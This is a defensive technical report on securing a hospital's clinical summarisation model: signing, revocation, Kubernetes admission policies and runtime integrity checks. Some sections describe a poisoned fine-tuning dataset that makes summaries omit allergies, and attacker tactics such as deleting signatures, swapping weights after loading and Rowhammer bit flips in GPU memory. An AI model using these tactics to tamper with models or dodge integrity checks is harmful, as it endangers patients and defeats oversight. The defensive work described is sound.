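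Dividing the roles limits the damage from a stolen key. According to Samuel and colleagues, an attacker who wants clients to accept a malicious file needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together, or enough root keys to replace them. The timestamp key alone allows only a freeze attack, which lasts until one of the other files expires. But many organisations also let a server sign snapshots automatically, so a single break-in could expose both the snapshot and timestamp keys. The targets keys are then the main obstacle, so the paper recommends requiring at least two signatures for the targets and root roles.

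### What expiring lists cost, especially offline

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes expiring timestamps as a trade-off. They prevent an attacker from hiding an update for long, but they also mean the hospital's list can expire if an attacker cuts off the network or an engineer forgets to fix a broken renewal job. The hospital then has to choose between stopping the summariser and running it with an out-of-date list.

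The article advises renewing timestamps two to three times as often as necessary, with an alert for every failure. A ten-day timestamp would therefore need renewing every three to five days. The article doesn't recommend expiring timestamps for most open-source projects, because they lack the staff to run the system. It describes them as reasonable for critical systems that already have round-the-clock on-call staff. A hospital has on-call staff, though they may not be responsible for its model repository.

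An air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, can't fetch a new timestamp at all. It has three main options:

- **Carrying copies in.** Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* tells administrators to copy the whole archive of trust files again after every update. With ten-day timestamps, someone would have to do this at least three times a month.
- **Bypassing TUF.** Sigstore's *package tuf* advises air-gapped users to give the program a trust root file directly. Nothing then stops working because a timestamp has expired, but the site goes on trusting a withdrawn key until someone replaces the file.
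- **Running a TUF repository inside the site.** A local server can renew the timestamp automatically. The timestamp then shows that clients have the site's latest list, but not that the list includes the outside world's latest withdrawals.

In all three cases, the delay depends on how often someone brings information into the site. The site should record the date of the last import and limit how old that import can be, because a valid local timestamp can make old information look current.

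Kliukovkin recommends plain keys or certificates for air-gapped clusters, arguing that keyless verification has to reach public services. That seems too strict, because the signature file already includes the log's proof, which a verifier with a copy of the trust root can check offline. A plain key would also leave the site without proof of the signing time.

### Ways to publish a withdrawal

TUF can distribute the hospital's own decisions, but the hospital also needs to learn about decisions by outside publishers, who can announce changes in several ways.

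**Revocation lists.** A certificate authority can publish a signed list of certificates that verifiers should reject. This method is old and widely supported, but it revokes whole certificates rather than individual claims. If a publisher revoked its certificate because of one bad model, verifiers would also reject every other model signed under it. In the published instructions for the OpenSSF model-signing tool, the certificate command takes a chain of certificates but no revocation list, so the hospital should test how its version handles a revoked certificate.

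Certificates that expire after ten minutes leave little need for a revocation list. Chainguard, which sells software-security products, calls this "implicit revocation" in *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths* and considers it more reliable than explicit revocation. Expiry stops a thief from using an old key to make new signatures. But if the thief signed a malicious model during the ten minutes, that signature will verify for years, because the log records that the certificate was valid at the time. Chainguard's better answer to this problem is to look up in the log exactly what someone signed and revoke trust in those artifacts.

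**Log monitoring.** A publisher that finds a rogue signature in the transparency log still needs a way to tell verifiers to reject it. Sigstore's *Security model* also says that misbehaviour by its own services might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. The hospital should at least check the log's entries for its signing identities against its release records every day.

**Vulnerability-status statements.** A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement is a trust assertion that tells customers whether a known vulnerability affects a product. It gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. If researchers found a flaw in the serving image's code for reading pickle files, the build team could issue a "not affected" statement, explaining that the vulnerable code never runs because the hospital's server reads only safetensors files.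 If the data team later started loading pickle files, someone would have to withdraw the statement.

Several VEX formats are in use, and a CycloneDX bill of materials can include the same information. VEX works better for flaws in code libraries than for poisoned models, which rarely have an entry in a public vulnerability database. A model-signing tool doesn't read VEX statements when it verifies a signature, so the hospital needs a separate program to read them.

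The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues is the main product of the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. An issuer registers a signed statement with a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its own rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can verify the receipt offline. If the issuer learns that an artifact's quality has changed, it should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject, which can supersede the old one.

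SCITT comes closest to what the hospital needs because it works on individual claims of any kind. It still leaves several problems to the verifier:

- The old statement's receipt remains valid. It proves that the service registered the statement, not that nothing has replaced it, so the verifier has to look for later statements.
- The architecture doesn't cover how participants notify one another of changes.
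- The order of the log may differ from the order in which issuers signed. Someone could register an old approval after its withdrawal, so statements need their own dates or sequence numbers.
- An issuer can decline to register bad news.
- Revoking stolen keys is outside its scope.

The IETF published the SCITT architecture as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. According to the IETF's status page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the programming interface is with the editors, and the IETF is due to discuss one format for receipts on 17 December 2026. OpenSSF model signatures can't be used directly as SCITT signed statements because SCITT requires a different encoding. A publisher could put the model signature inside a SCITT statement, but verifiers would need software for both formats.

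| Method | What it can withdraw | Can the model-signing tool use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | A certificate, with everything signed under it | Not through the published commands |
| Log monitoring | Nothing directly | Yes, keyless signatures go into the log |
| VEX | A claim about a known vulnerability | No, a separate program has to read it |
| SCITT | Any registered claim | Not directly |

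The hospital can keep a signed file of its own withdrawn assertions, with the reason for each, without waiting for a new standard. It can distribute the file through TUF so that verifiers notice if it is out of date. For outside components, the bill should record where each publisher announces withdrawals. If a publisher has no such place, the hospital should know that before it depends on the publisher's model.

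### A poisoned fine-tuning dataset

In November, a clinician notices that summaries leave out allergies whenever a note mentions a particular ward. The data team finds that someone added 200 altered notes to the raw data before the "prepare" step removed patients' names, but every digest and signature from then on was correct.

The hospital's training records show what came from the raw notes. In this drawing, an arrow means that one item went into another. (The tests also used the adapter and the base model.)

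```
                               base model ------+
                                    |           |
                                    v           v
raw notes --> prepared notes --> adapter --> release <-- serving image
                    |                          ^
                    +--> test notes --> test result
```

TAIBOM's linked objects would support this sort of tracing, but for the recall itself Safronov and colleagues only suggest exploring something similar to certificate revocation. TUF and SCITT supply one missing part, a way to publish the recall. Neither finds the artifacts that depend on a bad one. If every processing step has a signed record of its inputs and outputs, a short program can do that:

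```python
def affected(start, records):
    found = {start}
    queue = [start]
    while queue:
        digest = queue.pop()
        for record in records:
            if digest in record.inputs:
                new = record.outputs - found
                found |= new
                queue.extend(new)
    return found
```

The program starts from the digest of the raw notes and finds the prepared notes, the adapter, the test notes, the test result and the release. Staff then have to examine the assertions about each of these, because some of the assertions are still true.

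| Assertion | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The prepared notes are fit for training | Falls | They contain the altered notes |
| Records of the "prepare" and "fine-tune" steps | Survive | The steps happened as recorded |
| The adapter passed its tests | Needs new evidence | The test notes came from the same source |
| The adapter is approved for use | Falls | It relied on the dataset's approval and the test result |
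| The publisher's signature on the base model | Survives | The base model came first |
| The build system's signature on the serving image | Survives | The image contains neither the notes nor the adapter |
| The bill of materials | Survives as a record | It still lists what the release contained |
| The release is approved for use | Falls | It includes the adapter |

It would be a mistake to remove trust in everything downstream of the poisoned notes, the way revoking a certificate authority's certificate removes trust in everything below it. The training records are downstream of the notes, but they are still true, and they allowed the hospital to find the adapter. If staff revoked them, another team that used the same data could lose its means of finding out that the data was poisoned.

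The hospital should publish all the withdrawals in one update, so that no verifier receives the dataset's withdrawal without the adapter's. Before approving a new adapter, the hospital needs to clean the dataset and record how staff found the altered notes, do a new training run, and test the result on notes from another source that mention the ward. The new release then needs its own bill of materials.

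The publisher's signature on the base model is still valid, but the quality team tested the base model and the adapter together, so there is no test result to support restoring the service with the base model alone. The hospital cannot use adapter 3 either, because it had already withdrawn that adapter.

Tracing by digest can also miss models trained on copied data. If a researcher copied half of the notes into a spreadsheet and trained another model on it, the spreadsheet will have a different digest, and the program will miss that model unless the copying was recorded. The data team should therefore also search for the altered notes by their record numbers or distinctive phrases.

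### A stolen signing key

Suppose instead that the dataset is sound, but an intruder has copied the key the training server uses to sign its records. The hospital sends each signature to a timestamp authority, so it has independent evidence of when each record was signed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | The server signs the record for adapter 3 |
| 10 August | Last date on which the hospital can show that the key was safe |
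| 14 August | The server signs the record for adapter 4 |
| 20 August | Earliest trace of the intruder |
| 2 October | The server signs the record for adapter 5 |
| 6 October | The hospital discovers the theft and revokes the key |

The cut-off date determines which signatures remain valid. If the hospital used 6 October, it would accept anything the thief signed in the previous weeks. Even 20 August is too late, since the thief may have had access before leaving a trace. The safe choice is 10 August. A post on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026) proposes that each revocation include the time of the last signature known to predate the theft. Under this rule, the owner must re-sign any later genuine releases with a new key.

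| Signed record | Evidence of signing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter 3 | Timestamp of 3 June | Stands |
| Adapter 4 | Timestamp of 14 August | Falls unless other evidence supports it |
| Adapter 5 | Timestamp of 2 October | Falls unless other evidence supports it |
| An unfamiliar adapter | The statement is dated 1 June but has no timestamp | Falls |

The signature on the unfamiliar adapter is as mathematically valid as the others, but the thief could have made it in September and backdated it.

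Some verification tools are stricter. The Notary Project's software, which signs and verifies container images, accepts signatures timestamped before a certificate expired. If the certificate was revoked, however, it rejects even those timestamped before the revocation, because the key may have been stolen on a different date. That is a sound objection to using 6 October, but under the stricter rule the hospital would lose adapter 3's record as well. The standard format for revocation lists has an optional field for the date when the key was known or suspected to be stolen. A verifier that supported this field could apply a more precise rule.

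If the hospital can't establish any safe date, it can no longer trust any of the signatures. It also can't trust them if it never collected timestamps, unless it recorded when it first verified each signature.

Training records are harder to sign again than ordinary releases. A publisher can compare a released file with a trusted backup and sign its digest with a new key, but August's training run is over, so the training server can't record it again. The hospital might find adapter 4's digest in the job logs of a separate machine and in that night's backup. Someone could then sign a new statement describing this evidence. Without such evidence, the hospital has to train the adapter again or mark its origin as unverified.

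The theft also affects statements that other people signed. The quality team's key is safe, so its signature on the approval of adapter 4 is genuine. But the approval lists the training record as part of its basis, so it should be suspended along with that record. The test result stands because the team tested the adapter's actual bytes, however they were produced.

Samuel and colleagues describe two incidents from August 2008 that show what can go wrong in recovery. After intruders reached the server that signed packages for the Linux distribution Fedora, the project sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruders might have held. At Red Hat, an intruder got malicious versions of a remote-login program signed without extracting the key, which was stored in special hardware, and the company had no secure way to revoke trust in those versions. Samuel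 and colleagues treat being able to get files signed as equivalent to stealing the key. So even if the hospital keeps its key in a hardware module, it has to examine everything the module signed during a break-in.

The Update Framework (TUF) avoids Fedora's problem by giving the root role authority over the other keys. The managers sign a new root file that replaces the training server's key, and the thief can't forge that file with the stolen key alone. When the root keys change, enough holders of both the old and the new keys must sign the new root file. In TUF's example, the first root file requires two signatures and the second requires three, so the second is valid only with at least two signatures from the first file's keys and three from its own. A client that has been offline for a year downloads each root file it missed, in order, and checks each one against both the old and the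 new keys. If a thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold, the hospital has to deliver new root keys by another route.

With keyless signing, the intruder would steal a login instead of a long-term key. The hospital would close the account, list every log entry under that identity since the last safe date, and add any digest it didn't recognise to its list of withdrawn artifacts. It shouldn't just tell verifiers to reject the identity, because they would then also reject models signed before the theft.

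## Deciding whether a model may start

The hospital has many results for its summariser, such as matching digests, an approval with six days left and a licence named in the bill. The cluster can only start the pod or refuse it, so the hospital needs a policy that turns these results into that decision. Staff should write this policy before anything fails, because during an outage the quickest fix is to switch the check off.

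The hospital sets the policy, not the model's publisher. CoSAI recommends a "claimant model", in which producers sign claims about an artifact and consumers decide whose claims to trust and which rules to enforce. If a signed claim turns out to be false, each consumer can tighten its policy without waiting for anyone else.

### A policy for the summariser

In the table below, "block" keeps the pod from serving, "allow" lets it start, and "warn" lets it start and alerts a named person. A "restart" means starting another copy of a release whose exact files passed every check when the hospital first deployed it.

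| Result | New release | Restart | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks pass | Allow | Allow | |
| Digest mismatch | Block | Block | Nobody approved these files |
| Missing signature | Block | Block | An attacker who replaces the model can also delete its signature |
| Wrong signer | Block | Block | Anyone can make a valid signature with a key of their own |
| Expired approval | Block | Warn for seven days, then block | The files haven't changed, but their review is overdue |
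| Forbidden licence | Block | Warn until a date set by the legal team | The legal problem doesn't make the summaries less safe |
| Verifier unreachable | Block | Block after several retries | An attacker who can interrupt the network could otherwise skip the check |

The seven days run from the approval's expiry date. If they ran from each restart, a pod that restarted every week would never need a new approval. A withdrawn approval is more serious than an expired one, because someone has found a problem, so it should block restarts too.

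A restart can fail the licence check if the legal team shortens its list of permitted licences, or if someone corrects a mistake in the bill.

A program could apply the table like this:

```python
def decide(start, release, results, exceptions, now):
    decision = "allow"
    for check in REQUIRED_CHECKS:
        result = results.get(check, "not run")
        if result == "pass":
            continue
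        action = POLICY.get((start, check, result), "block")
        if action == "block" and exceptions.cover(release, check, result, now):
            action = "warn"
        if action == "block":
            return "block"
        decision = "warn"
    return decision
```

Here "start" is either "new" or "restart". The loop goes through the checks that the hospital requires. If it went through the results that arrived instead, a scanner that crashed and returned nothing would count as a scanner that found nothing wrong. For the same reason, any result that the policy doesn't mention leads to a block.

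Running every check at every start takes time, and each check needs its own settings. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) describes this problem for the project's own container images. Their signatures show that an image went through the official promotion process, but not how it was built. To check how it was built, a user has to know who builds each image, which identity signs its provenance and which repository it comes from, and few people do this check. The project's solution is a signed verification summary, which reports the outcome of such checks in one statement.

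The hospital's build system could likewise check the bill, the training records and the licence once, then sign a summary for that release's digest. The cluster would verify the summary, compare the digests and check for withdrawals. This makes the build system's key more valuable to a thief. The summary also needs an expiry date, like any other approval.

### Failing closed or failing open

Most missing signatures are probably accidents. Someone copies the weights and forgets the signature file, or a clean-up job deletes it as an unrecognised file. But it is unsafe to let a model start with only a warning when its signature is missing. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls storage can easily delete the signature beside the model. The attacker could replace the weights, delete the signature and wait for the next restart.

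A comparison of costs can seem to favour leniency. Let q be the share of failed checks that result from tampering, H the harm from running a tampered model, and D the harm from a blocked start. Blocking costs less when:

qH > D, or q > D/H

If a tampered model would do 50 times as much harm as an outage, the hospital should block when more than 2% of failures are attacks. For missing signatures, the share in past records might be well below that, but those records are a poor guide because q depends on the policy. Once the hospital lets unsigned models start, attackers have a strong reason to remove signatures. The formula works better for failures that an attacker can't easily cause. For example, someone with access to the storage can't make the quality team's approval expire early, so the table's rule for expired approvals can be more lenient.

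Blocking a model whose signature is missing lets an attacker who can delete the signature stop the service from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this as the correct trade-off. Blocking gives the attacker little extra power, because anyone who can delete the signature can usually delete the weights too, and then the pod can't start under any policy. The main drawback of blocking is likely to be accidental outages, such as when a copying script skips the signature file or a certificate service goes down.

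The hospital can reduce that cost in several ways:

- It can keep a second copy of the approved release, with its signature, in storage that the main storage account can't change.
- It can verify keyless signatures offline, as an air-gapped site would, so that fewer outside services have to be working.
- It can use its stored list of withdrawals while that list is still valid. If the hospital can't fetch a newer list, the check can still finish.
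- It can remember which files have already passed. Kliukovkin leaves the details of such a cache open, but requires it to identify models by digest and never by address.

A blocked start also doesn't stop pods that are already running. With its default settings, a Kubernetes Deployment keeps enough old pods running during an update until their replacements are ready. A deleted signature would therefore prevent the summariser from adding capacity or recovering from a crash, but wouldn't take it down at once. If it did go down, clinicians would have to read the full notes, which is slower but much safer than relying on summaries from an unknown model.

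For many admission rules, Kubernetes sends each request to an outside program through a call known as a webhook. The webhook's failure policy determines what happens if that program doesn't respond. With "Fail", Kubernetes rejects the request. With "Ignore", it continues as if the program had approved the request, so every request passes this check while the verifier is down.

"Fail" is the right setting for models, but it means a crashed verifier could prevent Kubernetes from starting any new pod that the verifier's rules cover, including the verifier's own replacement. Administrators usually run several copies of the verifier and exempt its namespace (a named division of the cluster) from the rules. Very few people should be able to create pods in that namespace, because the verifier checks nothing there.

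### A Kyverno policy that reads the bill

*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that refused a correctly signed model because of its licence. The design is for sites without an outside connection. Container images, the admission software and all the signatures enter the cluster together as one signed file. Pods mount each model as an image volume, so an admission rule can pin its exact bytes.

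The policy runs in Kyverno and has four rules.

| Rule | Example of a model that it refuses |
|---|---|
| The image comes from the site's own registry, by digest | One with a movable tag |
| The operator's key signed the image | One signed by a stranger |
| The operator's key signed an AIBOM for the image | One with signed weights but no bill |
| The bill lists a machine-learning model under Apache 2.0 or MIT | One under version 3 of the GPL only |

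Many policies have no equivalent of the licence rule. For example, Kyverno's sample policy *Verify CycloneDX SBOM (Keyless)* requires a CycloneDX bill signed by the expected identity, which establishes that the bill exists and who signed it. Mikhalev's policy also bases a decision on the bill's contents.

On 18 October 2026, Mikhalev's automated tests submitted seven pods. Kyverno admitted one and refused the other six, each under the rule it was meant to break. The refused models included an unsigned one, one signed with a stranger's key, one without a bill of materials, and a GPL-licensed one validly signed by the operator. A policy that checked only the registry, digest and signature would have admitted the GPL-licensed model. Mikhalev's policy verifies the bill's signature before reading its contents, so a model without a bill gets a clear refusal instead of a program error.

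The published rules test every image volume in a pod, so a pod with no image volumes passes them all. If the hospital's server downloaded its model from a storage bucket, the rules would not check the model. Before using the rules, the hospital would need to add one that covers or refuses such pods.

The licence rule is also satisfied if any one model in the bill has a permitted licence. Suppose that the hospital packages its base model and adapter in one image with one bill. If the adapter is under MIT and the base model is under the GPL, the image passes. A stricter rule would first collect all the machine-learning models from the verified bill in a list called "models", then test each one:

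```
models.size() > 0 &&
models.all(m, m.licenses.size() > 0 &&
  m.licenses.all(l, l.license.id in ['Apache-2.0', 'MIT']))
```

The size tests are needed because "all" is true of an empty list. Both versions look for a standard licence identifier. Some developers write their own licences for open-weight models, and CycloneDX then records a name instead of an identifier, so the hospital would have to add the licence names it accepts.

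No version of the rule can detect a false licence claim in a signed bill. The same key signs the images and the bills, so anyone who stole it could also supply a model with whatever bill the policy required.

Mikhalev's policy is one practitioner's reference design, and Mikhalev also wrote the tests. It is good evidence that current software can refuse a model because of what its bill declares, but it doesn't show how often such a policy would block legitimate models in a busy hospital or how much work keeping the bills accurate would take. The code is public, so others can inspect it and repeat the tests, which run daily and after every change.

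Where a refusal appears also matters. An engineer usually creates a Deployment, which contains a pod template, and Kubernetes then creates the pods. If a policy covers only pods, the Deployment seems to succeed but no pods appear. According to Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, Kyverno also extracts images from pod templates automatically, so it can refuse the Deployment when the engineer submits it. For other kinds of resource, the policy must specify where to find the images.

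### The Sigstore operator's start-up check

For a model on a mounted disk instead of in an image, the hospital can use the Sigstore tool that adds a verification step to labelled pods, called the model validation operator. (An operator, in this sense, is a program that manages something in a Kubernetes cluster.) It works like this:

1. An engineer creates a ModelValidation resource with the locations of the model and signature, and the signer's expected identity and login provider.
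2. The engineer adds the label "validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml", with the value "true", to the pod that will use the model.
3. When someone creates the pod, Kubernetes calls the operator's webhook. The webhook finds the label and adds an init container to the pod.
4. The init container runs the OpenSSF model-signing tool on the files.
5. If verification succeeds, the init container exits and the server starts. If it fails, the init container reports an error and Kubernetes holds the server back.

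A pod with a bad model therefore gets through admission but never answers a request.

The label is the main weakness. The operator ignores a pod without it, and Sigstore warns that adding the label to an existing pod has no effect until someone creates the pod again. An engineer who forgets the label gets a working service with no verification. The hospital can prevent this with an admission rule for the namespaces where models run:

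```
has(object.metadata.labels) &&
'validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml' in object.metadata.labels &&
object.metadata.labels['validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml'] == 'true'
```

A second rule should confirm that the pod contains the operator's init container. Kubernetes runs webhooks that change a pod before those that only accept or reject it, so this rule would catch a pod created while the operator's webhook was down.

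When Sigstore announced the operator, it supported only one ModelValidation resource per namespace. This is awkward for the hospital because one pod uses both a base model signed by the publisher and an adapter signed by the data team. The hospital could verify the two signatures in its build system, then sign a single manifest of all the files for the operator to check. It should also restrict who can edit the ModelValidation resource, since anyone who can change the expected identity can make the operator accept a different signer.

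The operator is still immature. Sigstore announced it as an early proof of concept and alpha software; its version number, 1.0.1, follows that of the signing tool. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:4276* (2026) announced a preview release in March 2026 for several versions of OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes platform. In the notes for version 1.4 of Red Hat's signing product, *Chapter 1. Introduction* still lists signing and verifying models as a Technology Preview. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews*, such features may be incomplete, and the company doesn't recommend them for production. By contrast, the 1.4 notes list Sigstore's policy-controller, which checks container images at admission, as generally available.

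For now, the hospital could try the operator in a test cluster. In production, it would be safer to package the model as an image and rely on admission control, or to write a small init container that runs the signing tool.

### KServe's proposed enforce and warn modes

Kliukovkin's proposal for checks in KServe's init container, RFC 5789, would let a model's specification include an optional section with the expected digest, the signature rules or both. The proposal's two modes differ in what happens when a check fails.

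In enforce mode, the init container exits with an error if verification fails, and the pod never starts serving. The same happens if the signature file is missing, the trust root is unreachable or the verifier crashes. In warn mode, the pod starts regardless, and KServe reports the result as a status on the service, an event and a metric. Kliukovkin describes warn mode as a temporary state for organisations that already run many unsigned models, and says it gives no integrity guarantee.

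The platform team would set a default mode for the whole cluster and could override it for a particular namespace. Only people with cluster-wide permissions could set an override, because otherwise a team with a late release could quietly switch itself to "warn" and leave it there.

These permissions don't stop someone who can edit the model's specification from replacing the expected digest with another model's, because the design assumes that the specification is trustworthy. The hospital would need a second person to review such edits.

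As of July 2026, the proposal was still under review at KServe. It leaves out models in image volumes because Kliukovkin thinks that admission control should handle those and that checking in both places would create "two half-trusted enforcement points". A hospital that used both delivery methods would therefore have to maintain two policies.

### Introducing a policy without causing an outage

If the hospital enforced all these rules at once, it would probably block some of its own legitimate models. It can find out which ones by first running the policy without blocking anything. Nirmata (2026), the company behind Kyverno, says every policy in its Nirmata Runtime product starts in a monitor mode that reports what the policy would have denied.

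Suppose the hospital's first week in monitor mode produces 40 would-be refusals. The hospital traces 31 to a copying job that leaves out signature files and 8 to an old adapter that nobody has approved. The last is a model that no one recognises. Fixing the copying job and reviewing the adapter would remove nearly all the disruption, but the unknown model needs investigating that day. A week with no would-be refusals would also be suspicious, since the policy might not be applied to any pods.

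The hospital could then enforce the policy in stages:

1. Block failing models in a test cluster.
2. Block new releases in production, but only warn about restarts.
3. Apply the full table in one namespace at a time.
4. Make enforcement the default for every namespace.

By default, Sigstore's policy-controller checks only namespaces with an opt-in label, according to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*. This suits a gradual rollout, but new namespaces go unchecked until someone labels them. Administrators can instead set the controller to check every namespace without an opt-out label. They should then control who can add that label.

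Each warning period needs an end date in the policy itself. Otherwise, "temporary" warnings can last for years, and attackers, as well as staff, can take advantage of the delay in enforcement.

### Emergency exceptions

Even a well-tested policy will sometimes block a model that the hospital needs. Staff should then be able to make a narrow exception without turning off the verifier. An invented exception might look like this:

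```json
{
  "id": "exception-19",
  "release": "sha256:8ac4...",
  "check": "signature",
  "result": "verifier unreachable",
  "reason": "Certificate service down; files match the last verified release",
  "approvedBy": ["clinical-lead", "security-lead"],
  "validFrom": "2026-12-04T22:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-05T02:00:00Z"
}
```

The exception applies to one result of one check on one release, for four hours. The two approvers sign it, and the verifier reads it from a place that the people deploying the model can't edit. A script must not be able to extend it. Pods that started under the exception may still be running after it expires, so the hospital also needs a list of them.

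Tools differ in how narrow their exceptions can be. Conforma, a policy checker that Red Hat supplies with its signing product, can now exempt a named component without relaxing the rules for unrelated images, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 3. New features and enhancements*. This is safer than exempting a whole namespace, but someone could put different files under the same component name, so it is better to exempt a specific digest where the tool supports it. The same release added an option to skip image signature checks in keyless mode. If an engineer adds this option to a deployment script during an outage and doesn't remove it, the exception becomes permanent, so the hospital should search its scripts for such options.

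No exception should cover a digest mismatch or a wrong signer. If the digest does not match, the hospital should fetch a clean copy. If a publisher has changed its signing identity, the hospital should confirm the change through another channel and update the policy.

An attacker can exploit the exception process by replacing the model, deleting its signature and waiting for tired staff to waive the check so that the service can restart. The hospital can prevent this by allowing an exception for a missing signature only when the files match digests it recorded during an earlier successful verification. In most cases, though, staff could restore the signature from the second copy instead.

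### Testing with planted failures

A policy that has never refused anything may not be working. Mikhalev's tests check for this by including models that the cluster must refuse, each for the expected reason.

An example policy in SUSE's *Sigstore host capabilities*, documentation for an unreleased version of an admission controller, shows why it matters which failures a test plants. The policy is supposed to check the signatures on a pod's main containers and init containers, but it collects the init containers' images only if the pod has a field called "initContainerImages". Kubernetes pods have no such field (the real one is "initContainers"), so the policy never collects those images and an unsigned init container would pass.

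The documentation then tests the policy on a pod with an unsigned main container, which the controller correctly refuses, but the test does not cover init containers. The gap would be serious for the hospital, because an attacker could replace the init container that checks the model with one that approves everything.

The policy's refusal message also wrongly names "kubewarden" as the organisation whose signature is missing, when the rule requires one from "opencontainers". The test doesn't expose this either, because the unsigned image causes an error before the controller can produce the message.

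The hospital's own tests could include these cases:

| Planted case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The approved release, unchanged | Starts |
| One changed byte in the weights | Digest mismatch |
| No signature file | Missing signature |
| A valid signature from a test key | Wrong signer |
| An unsigned image used only as an init container | Refusal that names the init container |
| A permitted adapter with a GPL base model | Forbidden licence |
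| A model on a mounted disk, with no validation label | Missing label |
| A new release whose approval expired yesterday | Expired approval |
| The approved release, with the verifier switched off | Verifier unreachable |
| A blocked release with an exception that expired an hour ago | The original reason for the block |

Each bad case should differ from the approved release in only one way, and the test should check the reason for refusal as well as the outcome. If the planted GPL model also had a mistyped registry address, the cluster would refuse it for the address, and a test that checked only for a refusal would pass even if the licence rule were broken. Mikhalev's policy blocks both unsigned models and models signed by a stranger, but it gives the same message for both. The hospital would want separate messages because a stranger's signature is more likely to mean an attack.

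The tests include the approved release because a broken cluster can refuse everything. Kliukovkin fixed two timing faults in KServe's own automated tests, which could run before the control software had fully started. With the failure policy set to "Fail", a cluster in that state might refuse every planted model, whether or not the rules worked. It would also refuse the approved release, which would expose the problem.

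The hospital should run the full set in a test cluster after every change to the policy or the verifier, and on a schedule in between. It can also test admission rules in production with Kubernetes' server-side dry run, which sends a request through admission control without creating the pod. A dry run doesn't start init containers, so it can't test the digest check.

Planted failures can't cover every flaw in the verifier. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a Sigstore vulnerability that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access, because the resulting certificates effectively never expired. A test with an ordinary expired certificate might well have missed the flaw. The hospital also has to follow security notices for its verifier, install the fixes, and rerun the planted failures on each new version.

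## Rechecking a running system and responding to failures

A start-up check covers only the moment when it runs. The hospital's summariser may then run for weeks, during which someone could alter its files, change the weights in memory or withdraw an approval it relies on. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, includes a verifier that compares a model's files with a signed manifest before loading them. In a test on a full-size model, the verifier rejected a copy with six altered blocks of weights, but it cannot detect changes made after the check.

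Gan and Ghodsi argue that users should check models regularly, and ideally before every use, because insiders can tamper with them. They cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. Hashing the whole model for every request would slow the summariser too much, so the hospital has to recheck at intervals, and it needs more than one kind of recheck.

| Change after the start-up check | Recheck that catches it |
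|---|---|
| Someone alters a model file on the disk | Hashing the files again |
| The server restarts and loads unchecked files | Hashing the files in the server's own start command |
| Someone alters the weights in GPU memory | Hashing the weights in GPU memory |
| Someone loads an unapproved adapter into the live server | Comparing the server's list of adapters with the approved release |
| Someone replaces the server program or operating system | Remote attestation of the machine |
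| The quality team withdraws its approval | Re-evaluating the signed claims |

Hashing the files is the easiest of these, but an attacker can get around it by replacing the weights file with an altered one, waiting for the server to load it and then putting the original back. Every later hash of the file matches the original, while the altered weights stay in GPU memory.

### Why a restart can make things worse

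Kubernetes can test a running container with liveness and readiness probes. If the container repeatedly fails its liveness probe, Kubernetes restarts it. If it fails its readiness probe, Kubernetes stops sending it requests but leaves it running.

Connecting the digest check to the liveness probe can cause a server to load altered weights, even though restarting a program fixes many other faults. Suppose the server loaded the correct weights at 8:00 and an attacker alters the file at 10:00. The summaries are still correct because the server is using the copy in GPU memory. At 10:05 the check finds the mismatch and Kubernetes restarts the container. The init container doesn't run again, so nothing stops the server from loading the altered file.

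The simplest protection is to have the command that starts the server hash the files, so that every restart repeats the check. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has had a beta feature, on by default, that can restart all of a pod's containers, including its init containers. The restart keeps the pod's volumes, so the init container has to hash the files already there or download them again. If the init container skips existing files, an altered file will remain. The restart also skips the usual grace period, so the server may lose summaries it was still writing.

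A restart is the right response to a fault that exists only in memory. *FATCAT* (2026) reports that one fault-injection pulse during a robot's start-up can make the robot behave dangerously until it shuts down. Reloading clean weights should remove such a fault.

### Weights altered in GPU memory

An attacker can alter memory without permission to write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in the rows beside them. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on NVIDIA GPUs and reduced models' accuracy by up to 80%.

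NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC) memory as the main defence. It repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, but can miss three. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to flip far more bits, producing between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation GPU with ECC off. Only two of these were triple flips that ECC would have missed, and 387 were double flips that it could have detected but not repaired.

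A double flip crashes the GPU. On one GPU with ECC on, this happened about once an hour, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. If each recovery took the full 20 minutes, the summariser would be down about a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also showed that an attacker could gain administrator rights with ECC on, which would let them switch off the rechecks.

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, so the hospital can avoid most of this risk by not sharing its GPUs with other customers. It should also monitor the GPU's count of corrected errors, which any user can read. A sudden rise could be an early sign of an attack or a failing chip.

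*FATCAT* recommends periodically hashing the weights in memory, either all of them while the model is idle or only those in the layers most important for safety. The second option seems unwise for the hospital, because the layers in that study control whether a model refuses harmful requests, and different layers may determine whether a summary mentions an allergy. Hashing a different part of the model each time until the checks have covered all of it would be safer.

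By Gan and Ghodsi's figures, hashing 14 GB on a workstation GPU should take no more than about four seconds, so doing it every hour would use about 0.1% of the GPU's time. An intruder with administrator rights could still make the hashing program report the expected digest. Spoczynski and Melara want the hardware to attest to the hashing itself, but they list that as a future capability.

*SILK* (2026) goes further and proposes authenticating weights as they move through memory during inference. The method requires changes to the accelerator's hardware, so the hospital can't add it to existing machines.

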